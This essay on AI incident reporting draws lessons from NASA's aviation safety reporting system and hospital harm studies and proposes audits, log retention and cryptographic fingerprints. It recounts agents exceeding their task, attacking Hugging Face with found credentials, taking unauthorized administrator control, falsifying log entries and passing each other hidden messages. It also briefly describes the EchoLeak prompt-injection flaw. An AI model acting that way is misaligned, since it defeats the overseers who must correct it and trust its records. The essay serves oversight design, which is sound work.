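In October 1974 a United Airlines flight had an incident that foreshadowed the crash of a TWA airliner that December, but United shared the lesson only with its own staff. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* includes both events in its history of the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which people in American aviation report mistakes and hazards confidentially.

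The FAA started a voluntary reporting programme in the spring of 1975. But pilots have an obvious reason not to confess to the agency that can suspend their licences. That August the FAA agreed that NASA, the space agency, would collect and analyse the reports instead. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it expected that guaranteed anonymity would bring in more information. NASA now handles a report in these steps:

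1. The reporter describes the event online or on a paper form. A strip at the top holds the reporter's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. They send reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the names still attached. They pass on urgent hazards without names.
3. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up details. NASA also combines reports about the same event.
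4. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the reporter without keeping a copy.
5. Staff delete anything else that could identify the people involved, add the most useful reports to a public database and destroy the originals.

Fewer than a fifth of the reports reach the public database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

The FAA can't use these reports to punish anyone, except over crimes and accidents. If it hears about the same mistake from someone else, such as an air traffic controller, it can record a violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence if four conditions are met. The mistake must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation in the previous five years. And the pilot must have sent NASA a report within ten days of the mistake, or of the date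 the pilot knew or should have known about it.

The stamped strip proves that the pilot met that deadline. After returning it, NASA has no way to tell the FAA who filed the report. The FAA wrote in 2021 that nobody's confidentiality had been breached under NASA's management.

People trust the system enough to use it. NASA has received more than two million reports, with the rate rising from about 400 a month in the early days to about 8,800 a month in 2023. By the end of 2023 it had sent out 7,436 safety alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. After one alert, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a piece of pavement for an active part of the airfield.

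Such fixes are worth having, but they don't show how many accidents the system has prevented. NASA also can't require anyone to fix a problem. According to the NTSB, the FAA ignored warnings about the helicopter route before the Potomac collision.

The FAA is still extending this approach. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) describes an October order that protects some of the safety information that industry groups share voluntarily.

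### Why two million reports don't produce a rate

NASA gets several thousand reports a year of aircraft straying from their assigned altitude. NASA's *Altitude Deviations* (2008) warns users of the data that these reports could cover more than half of all such cases or just a small fraction.

The same note uses an invented figure of 881 reports of aircraft that left their assigned track. If pilots report half of these events, there were 1,762, and if they report one in twenty, there were 17,620. If accurate, the reports show only that there were at least 881 events. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that the agency does not verify the reports it receives.

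Comparisons between places or years are unreliable too. Near misses can seem to cluster in one area because pilots there are keener on the programme. The number of reports fell by 39 percent between 2019 and 2020, presumably because the pandemic had grounded so many flights, so the fall isn't evidence that flying had become safer.

The FAA adds that some people may file a report to reduce their own blame, although it thinks this is becoming less common. Honest reporters also make mistakes, and even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's data.

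Anonymity makes these problems harder to solve, because nobody can ask the reporter more questions after NASA has returned the strip and destroyed the original. NASA thinks the real value is in the stories, which explain how and why things went wrong. That seems right, but it means a confidential reporting system for AI would not tell the public how often agents misbehave.

Some aviation reporting comes close to a full count. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that the FAA receives reports of about 91 percent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most of these reports come through one system, but at least ten others contribute. A bird often leaves a mark on the aircraft, and a pilot, a mechanic or a controller can report the collision. If only one person knows about an event, nobody else can report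 it.

### The harm that hospitals missed

American hospitals must track harm to patients to take part in Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. They rely heavily on staff to file incident reports. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) tested how well this works by comparing the reports with patients' medical records in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012).

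The inspector general's office randomly sampled 780 of the nearly one million Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. Reviewers looked for signs of harm, such as a diagnosis that the patient didn't have on arrival or a return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors then read the records of 420 flagged cases and identified 302 harmful events, ranging from temporary problems that needed treatment to deaths. The office then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had captured these events.

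The hospitals all had reporting systems. Of the 293 events they gave answers about, those systems had captured 40 (14 percent), including only two of the 18 that led to death or permanent disability.

Administrators thought that in 62 percent of all the events, staff had failed to recognise the harm as something to report, often because nobody had made an obvious mistake or the harm was a known side effect. Staff reported every patient's fall in the sample but only one of 17 problems with catheters. Another 25 percent of the events were of a kind that staff usually reported, and administrators suspected that staff had lacked time or believed a colleague would report them. Administrators have an interest in innocent explanations, but these fit the pattern of falls and catheters well.

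The true share may be somewhat higher than 14 percent. The office asked about the events two years later, and hospitals may have lost some reports or been reluctant to hand them over. The study also measured harm, which doesn't always involve an error.

The inspector general repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* gives the main result, and Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* has the detailed figures.

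| | Patients discharged in October 2008 | Patients discharged in October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful events that hospitals answered for | 293 | 266 |
| Captured by the hospital | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%) |
| Missed | 253 (86%) | 49% |
| Unclear | None | 16% |
| Investigated | 28 of the 40 | 17 of 48 with enough information |
| Led to changes | 5 | 11 |

The two studies did not measure quite the same thing, so the later figures, which look better, are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. The second study also counted other kinds of surveillance, and hospitals had flagged over half of the captured events by reviewing medical records. A hospital that searches its own records will find harm that no nurse reported, much as Anthropic found its incidents by searching transcripts.

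Legal duties to report made little difference. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to federal or state authorities, and hospitals reported five of them. Among the 2008 patients, hospitals reported 1 percent of harmful events to state systems, although state rules required them to report about 12 percent. HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting* attributes most of this gap to hospitals not identifying the events.

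A tougher reporting law for AI developers could fail for the same reason. In 2012 the inspector general mainly recommended a list of specific events that staff might need to report, because a broad instruction to report all harm had not worked. An AI developer could give its staff a similar list, including events such as an agent reaching the internet during a test that was supposed to be offline.

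### Checking a developer the same way

The inspector general could count the missed events because hospitals keep medical records for other reasons and outsiders were allowed to read them. An AI developer's transcripts could serve the same purpose.

However, about a quarter of hospital patients suffered harm, whereas in Anthropic's first search only about one transcript in 47,000 contained a serious incident. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have only a 2 percent chance of including one. Outside auditors would therefore have to screen a large collection first, as the health inspector general's reviewers did. They could then read a random sample of the transcripts that the screen did not flag, to estimate how many incidents it missed.

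Anthropic's largest search also started with a screen, but Anthropic designed and ran it, so the result is weaker evidence than an outside audit would provide.

### Confidential reports from AI staff

A system like NASA's might have helped at OpenAI in May and June 2026, when some staff had seen signs that agents were passing each other messages. Someone uneasy about the decision of 27 June could have described the events to an outside body without accusing a colleague.

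The FAA's ten-day deadline can run from when the pilot should have known about the mistake, whereas California's runs only from when the developer discovers the incident.

This system would be hard to copy for AI. The FAA can promise not to fine a pilot because it imposes the fines. An AI researcher is probably more worried about being fired, and no regulator can simply promise that won't happen. Researchers would have to rely mostly on confidentiality, but few people at a handful of companies would know about any given incident. If a report described agents taking over a German wiki, anyone who found the wiki could tell that the incident involved OpenAI, and colleagues might guess who wrote the report. A pilot's report is far less conspicuous because NASA gets over 100,000 reports a year from a large industry.

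Someone would also have to receive the reports, as NASA does for aviation. The attorney general is a poor choice because the office can sue. METR understands the subject but needs the companies' goodwill to get access. A government laboratory with no power to punish would be closer to NASA's role, if developers' staff trusted it.

Wei and Heim studied nine safety-critical American industries, including nuclear power, railways and medicine. They found that few reporting systems are meant both to learn from mistakes and to punish them, because the two aims require opposite designs. People won't volunteer their mistakes to an office that may fine them. Wei and Heim suggest that AI might need several systems, such as a voluntary one for learning and a separate one through which the public could prompt an audit. The American military similarly separates safety investigations from command investigations.

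They describe a reporting system by seven features, which make it easy to see how different the existing ones are.

| Feature | NASA's system | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning | Mostly accountability and informing the state |
| Who reports, and to whom | Anyone in aviation, to NASA | Developers or the public, to Cal OES |
| Type of incident | Safety | Safety and security |
| How close to harm | Hazards and near misses | Mostly severe harm that has already happened |
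| Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory for developers |
| Reporter's identity | Removed | Known, in a developer's report |
| What happens next | Alerts and a public database | Review and an anonymised annual summary |

AI has nothing like NASA's system, although volunteers run several public databases of AI incidents. These depend on news stories and voluntary submissions. According to Wei and Heim, most of the leading contributors to the best-known database come from civil society. A database of news stories could not have included the wiki before September 2026, because no journalist knew about it.

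Having several reporting systems also means that each receives only some of the relevant reports. One solution is a "federated" arrangement in which government, companies and non-profits all use the same reporting standard. Wei and Heim credit this idea to a 2024 paper by Dixon and Frase, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A common standard would make it easier to match a website owner's complaint about strange edits with a developer's report of agents operating outside their intended bounds, though it would not persuade anybody to report.

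The two proposals complement each other well. Wei and Heim focus on who should receive which reports, and Dixon and Frase on making the reports compatible. Neither does much about incidents that nobody has noticed.

### A federal investigator

The calls for a federal agency in September 2026, including Arnold and Llerena's, were a response to a different problem. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was public by then, but outside investigators had seen only what OpenAI agreed to show them.

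The obstacles METR and California's officials ran into suggest what powers such an agency would need. It would need the freedom to choose its own questions and dates, since OpenAI's terms kept its staff's decisions out of METR's review. It would need the power to order companies to preserve and hand over transcripts, which Cal OES can't do, and to interview employees about what they knew and when. It would also need the final say over what it published, with a narrow exception for details that would help an attacker.

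An investigating agency would need its own computing budget, because AI models would have to do much of the reading, as they did for METR on computing credit from OpenAI. Preferably, the agency's models would come from a company other than the one under investigation. Congress could fund the agency directly or charge developers a fee. A compulsory fee would be safer than a negotiated one, which a company could threaten to withhold. Public money doesn't guarantee independence, as the 2025 dismissals of inspectors general showed.

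The Potomac collision is the best evidence for using an outside agency, because the NTSB's inquiry was broader than the Army's and was published first. But this is one case, and investigators can take custody of wreckage in a river more easily than of a company's computers.

Critics can reasonably doubt that a government agency would have the expertise to analyse AI incidents in depth, and Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) share this worry in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. The NTSB borrows specialists from the companies involved but gives them no part in reaching the conclusions. That could work for AI, but there are only a few frontier developers, and the people who understand a model best usually work, or used to work, for the company that made it.

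Secrecy is harder to deal with because some evidence would be dangerous to publish, and if only a few officials can read it, the public has to trust those officials instead of the company. Ezell and colleagues suggest releasing part of the data or reporting regularly to an oversight body. Another possible compromise is to follow the NTSB, which publishes transcripts of cockpit recordings but not the audio.

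Delay is another problem. The NTSB took about a year to vote on the cause of the Potomac collision, and in that time a developer may replace the model involved in an incident several times. OpenAI had deactivated its research prototype by the time METR wanted to run experiments on it. But the NTSB issued urgent recommendations within six weeks of the collision, so an AI agency could also warn other developers before its final report.

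I would expect the dependence on companies to be the most stubborn problem.

Airliner crashes are public knowledge, but an agency investigating AI incidents would usually hear about them from the developer, and would then need the developer's staff to explain its systems. The agency could improve the investigation and publication of known incidents, but it could do little about unreported ones unless it also had the power to inspect records without waiting for an incident.

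Congress would also have to decide whether to keep the agency's conclusions out of lawsuits, as it has done with the NTSB's.

### What an investigation needs

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of an agent incident into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training and scaffolding (the ordinary software that connects a model to its tools). Contextual factors come from the agent's task and surroundings. Cognitive errors are visible failures in what the agent noticed, understood, decided or did.

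The Hugging Face attack had causes of each kind. OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded cheating. The agents found working credentials online, and some of the test's tasks may have been impossible. Many agents then acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and went ahead anyway.

To tell such causes apart, investigators need several kinds of record:

- activity logs, with everything that went into and came out of the model and the software around it, including its written reasoning
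- documents about the system, the exact version of the model, and a history of changes to it
- information about the tools, such as what each one allowed the agent to do and how the agent got access

For serious incidents they may also need access to the model, so that they can rerun the events.

Ezell and colleagues illustrate the gap with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that researchers reported in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public notices described what could happen, but outsiders could not tell whether Copilot had misidentified the instructions as a user's request or had identified them correctly and followed them anyway. The logs and the model's written reasoning might have settled that, although such reasoning doesn't always match how a model reached its answer.

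They recommend that developers put a redacted log in the incident report and keep the full one for investigators. Developers would store complete logs for a set period, and for longer if an investigation might follow or if the agent was doing something risky, such as handling money.

The length of that period matters. In 2025 Anthropic normally kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. It evidently keeps test transcripts longer, because it found its fourth incident months later. Under a 30-day rule, Anthropic would have deleted the transcripts of that incident before anyone looked for it. A law requiring developers to keep internal test transcripts for at least a year or two would cover delays like this one.

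### Who could hold the logs

The simplest arrangement leaves the logs with the developer and makes it illegal to delete them early. This is cheap, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if the developer had broken the rule.

Alternatively, the developer's systems could automatically send a full, encrypted copy of the logs to a third party, while an investigator held the key. The third party could not read the logs, the investigator could not open them without asking the third party for the file, and the developer could not destroy that copy. The Rangers were able to burn Pat Tillman's uniform because they had the only one.

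The agents can also threaten the logs, since some of those in the Hugging Face attack falsified entries. A separate system should therefore record what an agent does, running outside the agent's environment and using passwords the agent can't reach. It could write to storage that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change old ones. The separation would have to withstand agents' attempts to get past it, since OpenAI's agents took unauthorized administrator control of an internal service.

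### What a fingerprint can prove

A developer could also deposit only a log's cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, which is a string of characters calculated from the file and much shorter than the log itself. Anyone who has the same file gets the same fingerprint, and even a small change to the file produces a different one.

In a toy version, a log records how many files an agent copied in each of three steps: 12, 40 and 7. The developer starts with 1 and, for each entry, multiplies the running total by 31, adds the entry and keeps the last three digits. The total goes from 1 to 43, then 373, then 570. The developer deposits 570 with a third party.

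| What happened | Log the investigator receives | Fingerprint on deposit | Fingerprint of the log received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changed anything | 12, 40, 7 | 570 | 570 |
| Someone changed 40 to 4 after the deposit | 12, 4, 7 | 570 | 454 |
| Someone deleted 40 before the deposit | 12, 7 | 340 | 340 |

In the second row the fingerprints differ, so the investigator knows that someone changed the log. In the third they match, although the most important entry is missing. Matching fingerprints show that a log has not changed since it was deposited, but not that it was complete or true at the time.

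The toy function has only 1,000 possible results, so a cheat could easily find another log that produces 570. SHA-256, a widely used real function, has about 10^77 possible results, and its designers intended it to be practically impossible to find two files with the same fingerprint.

Frequent deposits leave less time for tampering. If the logging system sends a fingerprint every minute, anyone who wants to remove an entry without detection has to do it within that minute. The system can also number the entries and include the previous fingerprint in each new calculation, which makes it hard to remove a whole day's entries later. These measures don't help if somebody switched off the logging or never connected it to a particular test.

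Investigators can test for missing logs only by comparing the logs they have with a separate record, as METR did with the agents' message board. Hugging Face's records and bills for computing time could provide similar checks. A fingerprint of METR's first, incomplete collection of transcripts would still have matched that collection, so it would not have shown that any were missing.

Deposits would also prove that a log exists. In the Tesla case, the plaintiffs had to prove this themselves from the car's computer. But a company that had not read its logs could still honestly say that it knew of no incidents. A duty to search the logs would remove that excuse.

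### Privacy and trade secrets

Complete logs can contain personal data, passwords and confidential documents. Ezell and colleagues note that privacy rules and contracts may stop a developer from keeping some logs or showing them to outsiders. OpenAI and Anthropic also let approved customers choose to have no data stored. An investigator may then have nothing to examine, so Ezell and colleagues suggest limiting who qualifies.

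Internal tests are a better place to start. The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's four incidents all happened in tests, where the logs contain few customer conversations. The logs can still contain other people's secrets that agents pick up as they work, such as the Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI's agents had stored. A central archive of such logs would attract hackers, which is a good reason to encrypt the copies and keep them no longer than necessary.

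Developers also worry about competitors, because transcripts can show how a company trains and tests its models. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence in November for a related reason. A fingerprint avoids this problem almost entirely because it reveals nothing useful about a long log. Full copies need stricter rules, such as letting investigators read them only in a secure room and publish only the parts that support their findings.

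Trade secrets are a good reason to limit who reads a log, but they don't justify deleting it or letting the company alone decide whether anyone may read it.

### Which arrangement helps where

In the table, "evidence" means a study or real case, usually from another field, supports the entry. "Argument" means the entry rests on reasoning alone. A dash means the arrangement does little at that point.

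| Arrangement | Noticing | Classifying | Investigating | Releasing | Correcting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports from staff | Evidence: NASA receives over 100,000 a year | Argument: analysts see patterns that one reporter can't | — | Evidence: NASA publishes some reports, without names | — |
| Outside audit of a sample of records | Evidence: the hospital study found 253 events that hospitals' systems had missed | Evidence: Army casualty surveys identified friendly fire that official records did not | — | Argument: auditors can publish totals without private details | Evidence: the surveys discredited the 2 percent estimate |
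| Federal investigation agency | — | Argument: it would not have to accept the company's label | Evidence: the NTSB's inquiry was broader than the Army's | Evidence: the NTSB published months before the Army | Argument: it could publicly contradict a false first account |
| Shared reporting standard | Argument: a victim's report could reveal an incident | Argument: everyone would use the same categories | — | — | Argument: conflicting reports would be easier to spot |
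| Full logs with a third party | — | Argument: investigators could check the company's label | Evidence: Hugging Face's own records helped to confirm the timing of the attack | Argument: the company could not deny having the log | Evidence: data from the car contradicted Tesla's first answer |
| Fingerprints with a third party | — | — | Argument: they would expose later changes, but not omissions | Argument: they would prove that a log exists | Argument: a company could not quietly rewrite its log to fit its story |
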